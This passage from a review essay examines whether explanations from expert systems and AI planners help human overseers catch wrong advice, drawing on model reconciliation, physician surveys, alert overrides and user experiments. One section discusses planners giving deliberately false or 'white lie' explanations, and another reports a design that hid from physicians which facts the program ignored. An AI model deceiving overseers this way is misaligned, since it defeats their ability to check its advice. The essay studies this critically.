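To explain strategy this way, the developers have to write all of it as tasks and metarules. The program can't explain steps written in ordinary code, so the team had to rewrite two of MYCIN's low-level functions. Their trials also suggested that users need to understand the medical concepts before they can appreciate an explanation of strategy. The metarules also have no justifications, so a student can learn that the program asks general questions before specific ones, but not why that is a good policy.

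### An argument built for the reader

XPLAIN and NEOMYCIN explain the knowledge that shaped or ran the program. Wick and Thompson (1992), by contrast, argued in *Reconstructive expert system explanation* that traces suit the engineers who maintain a system better than the people who use it, and that a good explanation often has to reorganise the line of reasoning and add information. Lacave and Díez note that people do this too when they explain how they solved a problem, skipping steps and sometimes adding arguments that played no part in solving it.

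In Wick and Thompson's prototype, REX, the advice program passes on clues about its reasoning. A filter selects some of them, a separate program uses its own knowledge to build an argument around them, and another module puts the result into English. Developers don't have to redesign the advice program, but they need a second body of knowledge for the explainer.

A reconstructed explanation may no longer be faithful to the adviser's reasoning. In the convoy example from the first section, the adviser closed the ford because a gauge had recorded 60 mm of rain. A reconstructed explanation might read, "Heavy rain in the hills has raised the river, and fords here usually stay closed for two days after such rain." This is easier to follow than three numbered rules, but the adviser never used the claim about two days, and the explanation omits the gauge reading. Disproving the claim would not affect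 the actual basis for the recommendation, whereas finding that the gauge was broken would overturn it. An officer cannot tell from the explanation which of the two is worth checking. Language models that retell traces in prose can create the same problem.

### Preconditions, effects and the plan not chosen

A planning program, or planner, looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the present situation to a goal. Its model describes the situation, the goal and the available actions. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before it can happen, and effects, which it makes true or false. Each action also uses some amount of a resource, such as time, and the planner normally looks for the sequence that reaches the goal using the least.

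*Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues, 2017) uses the example of Fetch, a one-armed robot that has to carry a block across a room. Its plan is to pick up the block, tuck in its arm, move, and put the block down. A person might consider the tuck a waste of time, but the robot could topple over if it moved without its arm tucked and its body lowered. Both are preconditions for moving, and the tuck action achieves both.

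A trace of preconditions and effects can show that a plan will work if the model is right, but not that it is better than the plan the operator had in mind. People who ask for an explanation often want to know why the planner produced this plan instead of another. *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions* (2021) treats such a question as an extra constraint on the planning problem. If a commander asks why the convoy isn't using the bridge, the planner searches for a plan that must use the bridge. The commander can then compare the two plans, though the comparison still depends on the planner's data.

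### Model reconciliation

Chakraborti, Kambhampati and their co-authors start from the idea that a plan looks wrong to someone because that person's model of the problem differs from the planner's. Let M_R be the planner's model, M_H the person's model, C(π, M) the cost of plan π in model M, and C*(M) the cost of the cheapest plan in that model. The plan needs explaining when

C(π, M_R) = C*(M_R)  but  C(π, M_H) > C*(M_H).

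An explanation is a set of changes E to the person's model after which the plan is the cheapest there too:

C(π, M_H + E) = C*(M_H + E).

The preferred explanation is the smallest set that satisfies this condition. To find it, the program starts from the person's model, changes one fact at a time to match the planner's, and tests whether the plan is now the best. For Fetch, the single fact that moving requires a tucked arm is enough.

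A minimal explanation may stop being valid when the person learns more about the planner's model. If the person later learns that moving also requires a lowered body, but not that tucking the arm lowers it, the plan appears to lack a step. To prevent this, Chakraborti and colleagues define a stricter kind of explanation that must stay valid whatever else the person learns about the model. For Fetch, it states that tucking the arm lowers the body and that moving requires a lowered body.

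They tested the search on standard planning problems after deleting parts of the person's model at random. In a block-stacking domain with ten differences between the models, the minimal explanation contained only two or three facts, but in a delivery domain with five differences it contained four or five. On one block-stacking problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten.

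The method assumes that the planner already has the person's model, and that the person can work out the best plan from a set of facts as well as the planner can. A tired commander may have the right facts and still not see why those facts favour the ford.

### The bridge and the ford

In an invented example, a commander expects a convoy to cross a bridge and arrive in 3 hours. The planner instead recommends a ford, which takes 5 hours. Its data differ from the commander's beliefs in three ways. In the data, the bridge is rated for 20 tonnes, too little for the convoy's 30-tonne truck; a checkpoint adds an hour to the bridge route; and a fuel depot is open, though the commander knows it closed last week.

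The program tries these differences one at a time. The checkpoint lengthens the bridge route to 4 hours, which is still faster than the ford. The depot doesn't affect either route. The load rating is too low for the truck, which rules out the bridge and makes the ford the best choice, so this difference alone explains the plan.

Now suppose that army engineers strengthened the bridge yesterday and nobody updated the database.

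| Model of the situation | Bridge | Ford | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commander before the explanation | 3 hours | 5 hours | Bridge |
| Planner | Impossible | 5 hours | Ford |
| Commander after the explanation | Impossible | 5 hours | Ford |
| Actual situation | 4 hours | 5 hours | Bridge |

The commander was about to reject a wrong recommendation but accepted it because of the explanation. If the load rating had been current, the same explanation would have kept a 30-tonne truck off a 20-tonne bridge. The explanation was faithful and met the mathematical condition, but that condition compares the plan only with two models, not with the real bridge. *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (2024), a book-length treatment of the method, keeps the same definition, under which an explanation succeeds when the planner's best plan is also the best in the person's updated model.

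The commander can see from the explanation exactly what to check. If a ten-minute call to the engineers would settle the question, and only time mattered, it would be worth making whenever the chance of an outdated record was more than one in six. A date beside the load rating would help the commander estimate that chance.

Choosing the fewest facts also removed a warning. A full list of differences would have included the closed fuel depot, and a commander who saw it would have realised that the planner's data were at least a week old. The algorithm left the depot out because it did not affect the choice of route.

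Chakraborti and colleagues allow that a person may dispute an explanation and get the planner's model changed instead. They suggest that when nobody knows which model is right, the planner may need to consider several and narrow them down in conversation. But their algorithm changes only the person's model, bringing it closer to the planner's.

### Explanations that are false on purpose

The algorithm at least requires every change to agree with the planner's own model. Chakraborti and colleagues point out that without this requirement, a planner could deceive people by giving explanations that contradict its own model. They acknowledge serious ethical concerns, but also call white lies a neglected and promising research topic.

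A program that looks for the shortest explanation, without requiring it to be true, could even choose a false one. In a different version of the example, the bridge can carry the truck, but a checkpoint adds 1 hour to the 3-hour route and roadworks add 1.5 hours. The bridge route then takes 5.5 hours, and the true explanation for choosing the ford must include both delays, since neither is enough alone. The false statement that the bridge has collapsed would explain the choice on its own.

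Swartout argued for white lies in 1983 because teachers often give a simplified account first and correct it later. One version of the Digitalis Advisor cut the dose by a fixed percentage when potassium fell below a threshold, and a later version made larger cuts for lower levels. Swartout suggested describing the threshold rule first, because it is easier to understand, and then explaining how the current program differs.

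This may work in a classroom, but it is risky when somebody is using the explanation to check a dose. A physician who has heard only about the fixed cut might see a small reduction for slightly low potassium and wrongly reject it, so the explanation has to be corrected before the physician decides.

Chakraborti and colleagues defend leaving things out of explanations. They compare it to doctors telling patients less than they tell colleagues, and to schools teaching Newton's physics before Einstein's. The second comparison is closer to Swartout's white lie, since Newton's laws are an approximation, not just an incomplete list of facts. Omissions and simplifications can do the same damage if they remove the detail that would have revealed an error to the operator.

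### What people tell each other

In a follow-up with the same main title, *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan and colleagues (2018) examined whether people explain plans the way the algorithm does. Students played the part of a robot searching a damaged building. The robot's teammate had an outdated map, and for each of 12 routes, the students marked changes on that map to convince the teammate that the route was correct and the shortest available.

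Twelve participants received only that instruction, and most of their explanations gave all the differences between the maps. Another ten were told to use as little information as they could, and most of theirs matched the algorithm's minimal explanation. So people could give minimal explanations but usually did not unless asked, perhaps because the maps differed in few places and there was no time limit. Many participants also added written notes, and they were less confident that map changes were sufficient than that they were necessary.

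This study did not measure how well the explanations worked for readers. It also used a setting in which the robot has the accurate map and the human teammate has the faulty one, but an overseer is most needed when the reverse is true.

Several minimal explanations can exist for the same plan, and *The Emerging Landscape of Explainable AI Planning and Decision Making* (2020) cites evidence that users value them differently even when they are equivalent in theory. Which explanation an operator receives can also affect oversight. If the planner's data showed that the bridge was too weak and that the road to it was flooded, either fact would explain why the plan used the ford. A commander who was told only about the bridge's load rating, and found it out of date, might send the convoy onto the flooded road.

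### Dialogues that locate a disagreement

*Dialogue-Based Explanations of Reasoning in Rule-based Systems*, by Xu, Collenette and colleagues, describes a program whose explanations don't assume that the user is the one who needs correcting. The program gives advice about Covid-19 restrictions and stores its reasoning as a tree. When the user asks why it reached a conclusion, it shows one rule and the facts that satisfied that rule, and the user can then question any of those facts. If the user asks why the program does not treat something as true, the roles switch and the program asks why the user does.

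In an example from Xu and colleagues, the program advises Sarah to isolate because she has been in contact with an infected person and, although vaccinated, has not taken a test. The user knows that Sarah has a negative PCR result, and has a rule that anyone with such a result has taken a test. The program lacks that rule, so no trace could have displayed it, but the dialogue leads to it. Xu and colleagues also prove that these dialogues always end and always find a difference in facts or rules if one exists.

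Twenty-four staff and students in a computer science department tested the method, each working through two scenarios. Of the participants, 83.3% preferred the dialogue to a diagram of the reasoning tree, and 75% found the dialogue easy to use. The trees had fewer than ten levels, and computer scientists are more used to rules than most operators are. The test did not measure how many wrong recommendations people rejected.

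A dialogue of this kind would suit the commander at the bridge better than a one-sided explanation. The commander could ask why the bridge was unusable, follow the answer to the load rating, and see that the program had been given this figure as a fact. Somebody would still have to call the engineers to find out who was right. The dialogue also starts only if the commander disagrees with the planner, which wouldn't happen if both models relied on the same outdated record.

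## What users ask for and what they do with explanations at work

An explanation can help an operator catch an error only if the operator reads it. In 1980, physicians ranked explanation as the most important ability a system could have, but users tend to ask for an explanation only when an answer looks odd.

### A survey of 146 physicians

In August 1980, fifteen physicians and computer scientists who were developing advice systems taught a tutorial on medical computing at Stanford. In *An Analysis of Physicians’ Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) surveyed everyone who registered. The 85 physicians who responded were 90% of those registered. Because people who sign up may be unusually keen on computers, Teach and Shortliffe also wrote to 149 randomly selected Stanford faculty members and affiliated community physicians. Of these, 61 (41%) replied, and none signed up for the tutorial.

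One part of the questionnaire listed 15 abilities a computer consultant might be expected to have. Physicians marked each from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and Teach and Shortliffe scored the answers from −2 to +2. A positive average means respondents considered the ability important.

| A consultation system should... | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| explain its diagnostic and treatment decisions | 1.42 |
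| be portable and available at any time and place | 1.14 |
| display an understanding of its own medical knowledge | 0.99 |
| display common sense | 0.75 |
| simulate physicians' thought processes | 0.64 |
| demand little effort to learn or use | 0.35 |
| never make an error in treatment planning | −0.25 |
| never make an incorrect diagnosis | −0.45 |
| become the standard for acceptable practice | −0.80 |

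Physicians rated explanation highest and agreed on it more than on any other ability (the standard deviation was 0.80, against 1.31 for never making an incorrect diagnosis). With 146 answers, the 1.87-point gap between those two items is far too large to be sampling noise.

Nobody asked the physicians to choose between explanation and accuracy, so these ratings do not show that they preferred explanation. The item about diagnosis was the statement that a system should never be wrong. A physician who knows that good colleagues make mistakes could reject that statement and still want a program to be right nearly every time. No item covered how often a program had to be right. Teach and Shortliffe conclude that physicians would accept a system that is as accurate as a human expert, provided it could also explain itself, show common sense, stay up to date and be easy to use.

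Physicians who expect a program to make some errors need a way to spot them, but none of the 15 items mentions this. Teach and Shortliffe end the article by recommending explanations that are "understandable and persuasive". They also predict that physicians will reject a system that gives advice dogmatically, however accurate it is. They may be right, but the survey didn't test this, since no respondent accepted or rejected any advice.

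The questionnaire also asked what effects physicians expected from consultation systems. On average they thought it unlikely that the systems would lead to "cookbook medicine" and diminish judgement (0.43, on a scale where positive means unlikely), but opinions varied widely. They were predicting whether they and their colleagues would rely too much on a kind of program that most of them had probably never used. Nearly half reported no experience with computers.

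### What a stated wish is evidence of

A survey like this is reasonable evidence about adoption, because if physicians say they want explanations, a program without them may go unused. It is much weaker evidence about oversight. A physician would give the same rating whether they wanted explanations to learn something, to defend a decision to a patient or a court, to feel reassured, or to check the advice. Ticking "strongly agree" also takes little effort, whereas reading a trace takes time with every patient.

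The samples also limit the result. Teach and Shortliffe say in a footnote that they cannot generalise with certainty to physicians nationally, because almost everyone in both groups was an academic or had an academic affiliation. Later they write that there is no reason to expect a markedly different result from a national survey. The footnote is safer to rely on. Subgroups hardly differed in what they demanded, which supports the later statement, but physicians in private practice were less optimistic about the effects of these systems (0.22 on average) than academics were (0.55).

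After the tutorial, half of the participants filled in the questionnaire again. Their average demand rating had risen from 0.44 to 0.72, with the order of the items unchanged, while their willingness to accept computer applications was about the same as before. Learning more about the programs apparently led physicians to demand more of them, although those who answered twice may have been the more interested participants.

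In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) ran four workshops in which specialists in psychology and computer science oversaw an AI system that graded student tests, then said what they wanted for the job. Each participant had 20 minutes to check 82 graded answers against a sample solution, less than 15 seconds per answer. A language model had assigned the points, so there was no rule trace to read, and the participants were neither clinicians nor military operators.

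Many overseers tried to check every test and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were happier with other approaches, such as learning where the AI was weak and looking for undeserved points there, or concentrating on borderline cases. Some preferred to focus on tests that were easy and enjoyable to grade. This may keep them motivated, but there's no reason to think the errors are in those tests.

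In the discussions afterwards, participants wanted insight into the AI's abilities and its decision process, much as the physicians had. They also wanted a clear idea of their own responsibilities, a meaningful part in the work, and contact with other overseers. A trace can't show them what the AI is good and bad at, because it covers a single case. Somebody has to collect the failures from many cases, as Clancey would have had his students do with MYCIN.

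### Users ask when something looks wrong

Dhaliwal and Benbasat (1996), in *The Use and Effects of Knowledge-based System Explanations*, proposed a framework for studying what people do with explanations. They suggested that whether users look at an explanation depends on their expertise, the type of explanation available, and how far they agree with the system. They also distinguished between possible effects on how people use explanations, what they learn, what they think of the system, and how well they judge.

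In one laboratory experiment, people thought aloud while using a knowledge-based system for financial analysis, and researchers analysed what they said. The users asked for explanations when something in the system's output seemed anomalous and they had trouble understanding it. Novices and experienced professionals differed in how much they used explanations and in what they used them for.

This is a sensible way to use limited time, but users may never question a wrong answer that looks plausible. Suppose a financial adviser program rates a company's ability to pay its short-term debts as good, roughly as the analyst expected. The program has counted a large unpaid invoice as money soon to arrive, but the customer who owes it went bankrupt last week. An explanation would list the invoice, and an analyst who saw the customer's name might remember the bankruptcy. The analyst would have asked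 for an explanation if the rating had been poor, but had no reason to open one for a rating that looked right.

Users who read explanations only when a recommendation looks odd can miss many errors. Suppose, as in the example in the first section, that a system gives 100 recommendations, of which 20 are wrong. The user opens the explanations for the 18 that look odd, of which 8 are wrong and 10 are right, and accepts the rest. Even if the user always reaches the correct verdict after reading an explanation, they reject only 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations. Better explanations would not raise that number, because the user never opens the explanations for the other 12.

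In this example, perfect explanations eliminate underreliance, since the user no longer rejects correct advice because it looks odd, but they leave most of the overreliance in place. The user's experience is also misleading, because 10 of the 18 explanations show that the machine was right after all, while the user doesn't learn of the 12 missed errors unless something goes wrong later.

Plausible errors are often ones the user would have made too, as when the commander and the planner rely on the same outdated bridge record. Expertise should help, because professionals have more precise expectations and can notice smaller departures from them. A novice may open explanations for sound advice that seems puzzling and skip those for bad advice that seems fine.

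One remedy is to have users read some explanations regardless of how the advice looks. If the user above also read the explanations for a random quarter of the 82 unremarkable recommendations, they would read about 20 more explanations and catch 3 more errors on average, or roughly seven explanations per extra error. That may be worthwhile for an analyst with a free afternoon but impossible for an air-defence operator with four minutes.

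### Gathering data for the machine

How a consultation is organised also affects whether people can question the advice. In *Cognitive Technologies* (1985), Woods described a typical session with a hypothetical computer consultant. The user starts the session, the machine determines what data it needs and prompts the user for them, the machine gives a solution, the user may request an explanation, and the user accepts or overrides the solution. The user's two jobs are to fetch data that the machine can't get and to filter out its bad solutions. Designers had worked on helping users enter data and getting them to accept the result, but had given them little help with filtering.

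Woods let readers judge how typical his example was. The example fits MYCIN's consultations well, since a physician might answer more than twenty questions in an order the program chose. Technicians were also data gatherers for the fault-diagnosis system that Roth, Bennett and Woods (1987) studied in *Human Interaction with an Intelligent Machine*.

Someone who spends the session answering questions has little chance to form a view of the whole case. They have nothing to compare the solution with, so they are less likely to notice anything odd about it. Woods quotes a circuit designer who complained that a wiring-layout program does the whole job itself until it fails to place the last five wires. The engineer then has to think through the problem from the beginning, because they don't know why the program put anything where it did.

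Woods also saw a problem in the gap between users' responsibility and their authority. Users are responsible for the outcome and can in principle overrule the machine, but in practice they can only accept or reject its solution. He expected some users to fall into finding grounds to reject whatever the machine proposed, and others never to override it because the consequences of doing so wrongly would be too serious for them. In either case, their decisions would stop depending on whether the advice was right, so d′, which measures how well they distinguish good advice from bad, would be near zero. Woods proposed using signal-detection theory to measure how well users filter a machine's solutions, and said that very little was known about what affects their performance.

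Woods reports that two designers, hoping to win physicians' acceptance, suggested letting them enter facts they considered important even if the program did not use those facts. A physician who typed in a worrying symptom would naturally assume that the recommendation took it into account. The rule trace would reveal the deception only to a physician who opened it, looked for the symptom and noticed that it was missing. Woods had also met developers of commercial systems who hesitated to show rule traces because competitors might collect enough of them to copy the product.

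People can give advice badly in the same way. Woods cites studies by Alty and Coombs of human advisers, in which the unsatisfactory sessions were the ones the adviser controlled. The adviser asked for particular facts, thought about them, and announced a solution with little explanation of how they had reached it. So the problem lies partly in the form of the consultation, and a better explanation at the end might not be enough.

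Like Woods's earlier work, *How to make automated systems team players* (2002), a chapter by Christoffersen and Woods, offers an argument rather than measurements. Christoffersen and Woods claim that many systems of people and machines perform adequately only because resourceful people compensate for machines that communicate badly. If so, explanations are hard to judge by results at work, because a good record could be due to operators who found ways around the trace. Christoffersen and Woods recommend that users be able to see what the machine is doing and will do next, and to redirect it. A trace shows users some of this but doesn't let them redirect the machine. A physician who disagreed with one of MYCIN's rules could read it but could not tell the program to proceed without it.

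### Alerts that physicians override

Hospitals now use rule-based advice on a large scale as alerts. When a physician orders a drug, the prescribing software checks the order against its rules and shows a warning if one matches, for example because the patient already takes a drug that interacts with the new one. The physician can then change the order or override the alert. Because the warnings appear without anyone asking, they can flag errors that look too plausible for the physician to question, but the physician still has to read them.

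Physicians' override rates vary widely. At a hospital in Medina, Saudi Arabia, physicians overrode 6,551 of 7,098 drug-interaction alerts (92.2%) in 2020, according to *An Evaluation of Drug-Drug Interaction Alerts Produced by Clinical Decision Support Systems* (Alanazi, alalawi and Aldosari, 2023). *The Reasons for Physicians and Pharmacists’ Acceptance of Clinical Support Systems*, also from Saudi Arabia, describes a sample of 46,212 medication alerts in which physicians overrode only 22% in the emergency room, 26% on the wards and 29% in outpatient clinics. It also cites override rates of 49% to 96% from other recent studies.

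Part of the variation may come from what counts as an override. In Medina, the reason physicians entered most often was "Will Monitor as Recommended" (33%), followed by "Will Adjust the Dose as Recommended" (27.1%). If these entries were sincere, physicians kept the drug but followed the alert's advice in about 60% of overrides. They would then have rejected about 37% of alerts instead of 92%. But an entered reason doesn't prove that anybody monitored the patient, and a busy physician may pick whichever reason closes the window fastest.

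We can't tell from the override rate, or from the agreement rate, whether the overrides were justified. Suppose 5 of every 100 alerts warn of a real danger and physicians override 92. If they read the alerts carefully, the 8 they heed could include all 5 real warnings. If they heed 8 at random, they will catch 0.4 of the 5 on average. To find out which is happening, a reviewer has to check the patient's record for each alert and judge whether the warning applied.

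Many overrides are justified, because some alerts are badly designed. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* lists several. One reminds physicians to verify the medicines that a new patient takes at home, and appears if the physician starts that task before the pharmacist has finished their part. Another prompts nurses to arrange a suicide assessment after they have completed one, and it relies on diagnoses such as depression in the patient's general problem list instead of the reason for admission. A trace for either alert would be faithful, since the rule's conditions were met. But the conditions were badly chosen, and a nurse who knows how the ward works can see that immediately.

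Alerts that vary in seriousness give better evidence about judgement. *Analyzing the impact of pharmacogenomics-guided nonsteroidal anti-inflammatory drug alerts in clinical practice* covers 2,361 alerts from 2020 to 2024 about common anti-inflammatory painkillers. The patients had gene variants that slow the breakdown of these drugs, either moderately ("intermediate metabolizers") or severely ("poor metabolizers"). Physicians overrode 882 of the alerts, or 37%. The rates below come from the published counts.

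| Group | Alerts | Overridden |
|---|---|---|
| No prior painkiller of this type | 949 | 4% |
| Prior painkiller of this type | 1,412 | 60% |
| Intermediate metabolizers | 2,019 | 39% |
| Poor metabolizers | 342 | 30% |
| Emergency physicians | 75 | 4% |
| Family and internal medicine | 1,008 | 52% |
| Rheumatologists | 112 | 57% |

Physicians usually overrode the alert when the patient had taken one of these painkillers before, and almost never when the patient was new to them. They may have reasoned that a patient who had tolerated the drug would tolerate it again. Past tolerance is relevant, and the genetic rule doesn't account for it. Or they may have been renewing an old prescription without much thought. This uncertainty also makes the differences between specialties hard to interpret, because rheumatologists probably see more patients who have taken these painkillers for years.

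Alert fatigue is the habit of dismissing warnings without considering them. According to *Identifying false-positive drug allergy alerts based on drug tolerance assertions*, repeated false alarms can make overriding automatic, so that clinicians miss the true ones. The same article links decision-support systems to reductions of up to 81% in medication errors among hospital patients, so a system that annoys its users may still help prevent errors. The painkiller alerts show no sign of growing fatigue. Physicians overrode 40% of them in 2020, 34% in 2022 and 40% in 2024, although a steady overall rate could hide individual physicians who had stopped reading them.

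Override logs show whether physicians overrode an alert, but not whether they read the reason for it. A physician who studies the warning and decides that the patient is safe leaves the same entry as one who dismisses it in half a second. The large effect of earlier painkiller use doesn't show that physicians read the alerts, because they can know a patient's history without doing so. The gap between poor and intermediate metabolizers is better evidence. Few physicians are likely to remember a patient's enzyme status, so if they overrode fewer alerts for the patients at higher risk, some of them had probably read the status on the screen or looked it up. But the gap is only about eight percentage points, and physicians still overrode 104 of the 342 alerts for poor metabolizers.

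## Experiments on whether explanations bring agreement or catch errors

In an experiment, researchers can decide in advance which advice is wrong, so they can test whether people who see an explanation reject more of the bad advice. They can't learn this from hospital override logs. The early experiments with auditors instead measured whether explanations made advice more acceptable.

### Auditors and persuasive reasons

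In *The Impact of Explanation Facilities on User Acceptance of Expert Systems Advice*, Ye and Johnson (1995) noted that there was little evidence that explanations made users accept an expert system's advice, although developers regarded explanation as one of such a system's most important abilities. They had 20 practising auditors evaluate the output of a simulated auditing expert system that offered traces, justifications and strategy explanations, and measured how the auditors' beliefs about its conclusions changed. Explanations made the advice more acceptable, and justifications changed beliefs the most.

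An invented case suggests why. An auditing program concludes that a company has set aside too little money for unpaid invoices. Its trace shows that the share of invoices more than 90 days overdue has risen from 8% to 15% while the reserve has stayed the same. The justification adds that the longer an invoice goes unpaid, the less likely the company is to collect the money. This is a good reason, but it applies to invoices in general. If a clerk entered the wrong dates and the real share is still 8%, the justification is still true but the conclusion is wrong. An auditor convinced by the justification would then be more confident in a mistake. The 15% in the trace is less persuasive, but the auditor needs to check it to catch the error.

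Ye and Johnson expected their findings to apply in fields like auditing, where decisions depend on judgement, have serious consequences and are hard to verify. In such fields it is also hard to tell whether a user was right to be convinced, so a change in the auditors' beliefs shows that they agreed more with the advice, but not whether they had good reason to.

Ye also ran a companion study with ten expert and ten novice auditors. A comparison between groups that small has at least an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is very large, about 1.3 standard deviations or more. A further experiment, *The explanation facility and the explanation effect*, tested with 41 auditors whether considering an explanation raises agreement instead of scrutiny. It might, because a reader following an explanation has to think through why the conclusion could be true, but not why it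 could be false. The auditor in the example would have spent several minutes thinking about late-paying customers without considering data entry.

The dissertation *An empirical investigation of the effect of variations in expert system explanation* found that users rated an expert system more favourably when it gave justifications. They even rated it easier to use, although the justifications had not changed its ease of use. This looks like general goodwill towards a program that gives reasons. If so, users' ratings are a poor guide to whether they examined those reasons. The dissertation also compared explanations that appeared automatically with ones that users had to request, and the results suggested that requiring even one keystroke could affect whether people looked at them.

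Like the auditors, clinicians found advice from machine-learning systems more convincing when it came with reasons from their own field. *Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* tested a prediction alone, a prediction with SHAP values (numbers showing how far each input pushed the prediction up or down) and a prediction with both SHAP values and an explanation in clinical terms. Acceptance and trust were highest when clinicians also received the clinical explanation.

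### When more agreement is better oversight

When explanations increase agreement with correct advice, that counts as oversight only if they also reduce agreement with wrong advice. In the worked example in the first section, agreement rose for both. An experiment in which all the advice is correct can't reveal this, and a participant who accepted everything without reading it would get a perfect score.

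The experiment therefore has to include wrong advice. Will did this with engineers, who worked with a faulty expert system. A rule that is nearly right makes a better test than one that is obviously wrong, because it produces plausible advice and an orderly trace. Anyone might reject a recommendation to give a child a hundred times the normal dose, with or without an explanation.

### Insulin advice from slightly wrong rules

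Van der Waa, Nieuwburg and colleagues used rules of this kind in *Evaluating XAI* (2021). Their participants imagined having type 1 diabetes and decided whether to take more or less insulin than usual before a meal. Each case gave three facts, such as the temperature, hours of sleep and planned exercise, and a fictitious system advised a higher or lower dose. One group saw only the advice. A second group also saw a rule-based explanation that named the decisive fact and the values at which the advice would change. A third group saw two similar past cases, one where the same advice had been right and one where the opposite advice had been right.

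The first experiment tested how well 45 members of the public understood a system that was always right. After 18 practice cases, participants saw 30 new ones and had to predict the system's advice and name the fact that decided it. Even without explanations, people named the decisive fact nearly 70% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. The group with rule-based explanations did significantly better at this than the other two groups. But neither kind of explanation made people significantly better at predicting the advice (p = 0.264).

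So people learned, for example, that temperature mattered, but perhaps not the temperature at which the advice changed. They also overestimated their understanding. The rule-based group rated its understanding higher than the group without explanations did, but across participants these ratings did not correlate significantly with either test score (r = −0.007 for predicting the advice).

The second experiment, with 45 new participants, included wrong advice. Van der Waa and colleagues changed some of the system's thresholds but kept the original rules as the correct answers. For example, the correct rules called for a higher dose above 26°C, but the system applied that rule only above 31°C. For exercise, the correct threshold was 17 minutes and the system's was 20. The system was right 66.7% of the time. Participants first worked through 18 practice cases, learning after each decision whether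 it was correct, and then 30 test cases.

A rule-based explanation in this experiment could be faithful without helping participants find the error, because it accurately showed a rule whose threshold was wrong. Participants could learn that 31 degrees was too high only by remembering what had happened in practice on days between 27 and 31 degrees. MYCIN's age limit for tetracycline raised the same difficulty, since a physician could read the number but not check it.

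Van der Waa and colleagues found that people given rule-based explanations followed the advice more often than people given no explanation (p = 0.049), and that explanations based on past cases had a stronger effect (p < 0.001). Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.192). The researchers conclude that explanations lead people to follow advice more often, even when it is incorrect.

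The two measures they report are how often people followed the advice and how often they were right. Neither gives the number of wrong recommendations that people accepted, but with only two possible doses, we can work it out. Let F be the number of recommendations followed, C the number of correct decisions, w the number of wrong recommendations, a the number of right ones accepted and b the number of wrong ones accepted. Then F = a + b. Correct decisions come from accepting right advice or rejecting wrong advice, so C = a + (w − b). Subtracting the second equation from the first gives

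b = (F − C + w) / 2.

Acceptance of wrong advice therefore rises whenever the number of recommendations followed rises by more than the number of correct decisions. If accuracy stays the same, half of the extra acceptances are mistakes. An invented participant facing 20 right and 10 wrong recommendations shows this:

| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 16 | 18 |
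| Wrong advice accepted | 5 | 7 |
| Recommendations followed | 21 | 25 |
| Correct decisions | 21 | 21 |

The evidence for rule-based explanations is less firm than the conclusion suggests. Van der Waa and colleagues excluded one person in the rule-based group as an outlier, who had followed the advice only a third of the time. The p-value of 0.049 comes from the analysis without this person, so the finding depends on leaving out the most sceptical member of a group of about 15. With groups that small, the experiment could also easily have missed a real improvement in accuracy. Average accuracy did rise slightly with explanations, most of all with past cases. The stronger evidence of persuasion is also for past cases, which are not rule traces.

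Participants also judged the system's reliability poorly. In the first experiment, where it was never wrong and they received no feedback, they estimated its accuracy at 75.2% on average. In the second, where it was wrong a third of the time and they had seen 6 errors in 18 practice cases, their average estimate was 74.8%. Several said afterwards that the explanations were useful but gave no causal reason for the rules. Such a reason might have helped them remember which way temperature affects the dose, but they could not have used it to work out whether the limit should be 26 or 31 degrees.

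### An unreliable adviser in a restaurant game

*I Can Do Better Than Your AI* (Schaffer, O'Donovan and colleagues, 2019) let people choose whether to look at the advice, whereas everyone in the second insulin experiment saw it in every case. The 529 online participants played a game in which three diners repeatedly eat together, each ordering a hotdog or a lobster, and split the bill. In any single round lobster earns a diner more points, but everyone does better if all three order hotdogs than if all three order lobster. The other two diners were programs that usually copied the participant's previous order but sometimes departed from it at random, so the participant had to work out how often they would order a hotdog after he or she had ordered lobster.

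Participants could move the mouse over an adviser called the Dining Guru to see which dish it recommended. The adviser estimated how often the other diners would respond in kind and calculated the average points each dish would earn. In half of the conditions, the explanation was a bar chart of these two averages, shown above the recommendation. The chart faithfully summarizes the calculation, but it is not a trace of rules.

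Schaffer and colleagues also varied how wrong the adviser was. The version without added error used its estimates unchanged. The weak-error version randomly shifted them by up to 25 percentage points, so a true rate of 65% could become anything from 40% to 90%. In the full-error version, the shift was up to 50 points, and the recommendation changed almost every round. The table gives the share of best possible moves that each version would have made and the share that participants made.

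| Game | Adviser, no added error | Adviser, weak error | Adviser, full error | Participants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lobster best) | 92% | 75% | 63% | 70% |
| 2 (hotdog best) | 65% | 62% | 56% | 46% |
| 3 (lobster best) | 79% | 69% | 60% | 62% |
| All games | 78% | 68% | 60% | 59% |

On average, people followed the adviser in only about a third of rounds, so underreliance was the greater problem. Even the worst adviser did as well overall as the average participant, although participants beat it in the first and third games. In this game, following the adviser more often would therefore usually have improved results or left them unchanged.

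The explanation had no general effect on how often people followed the advice. For oversight, the most important question is whether it made them follow good advisers more and bad advisers less. Schaffer and colleagues included combinations of explanation and error in their exploratory analysis and report no significant effect of this kind. The bar chart could have helped, because in the automatic version only the chart made the adviser's errors noticeable.

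Giving people part of the work did make a difference. In a manual version of the adviser, participants had to set two sliders to their own estimates of the other diners' behaviour before they received a recommendation. They followed the advice less when it contained errors, while people who used the automatic version did not. Setting the sliders required participants to form a view of the situation, so they could notice when the recommendation did not fit it. This supports Woods's complaint that users who only gather data for a machine have little to compare its answer with, although these participants also had to interpret what they had seen.

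### Expertise, real and claimed

Schaffer and colleagues measured expertise in two ways. Participants rated their familiarity with this type of game before playing, and after training they took an eleven-question test on the rules and on which dish to order in given situations. People who claimed more familiarity scored lower on the test (a correlation of −0.30) and made slightly fewer good moves. They also said they trusted the adviser more, but followed its advice less.

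The explanation affected only the quarter of participants who claimed the least familiarity with the game. In that group, the share of rounds in which people followed the advice rose from about 30% to about 40%. These participants probably knew the game better than average, because those who claimed more familiarity tended to score lower on the test.

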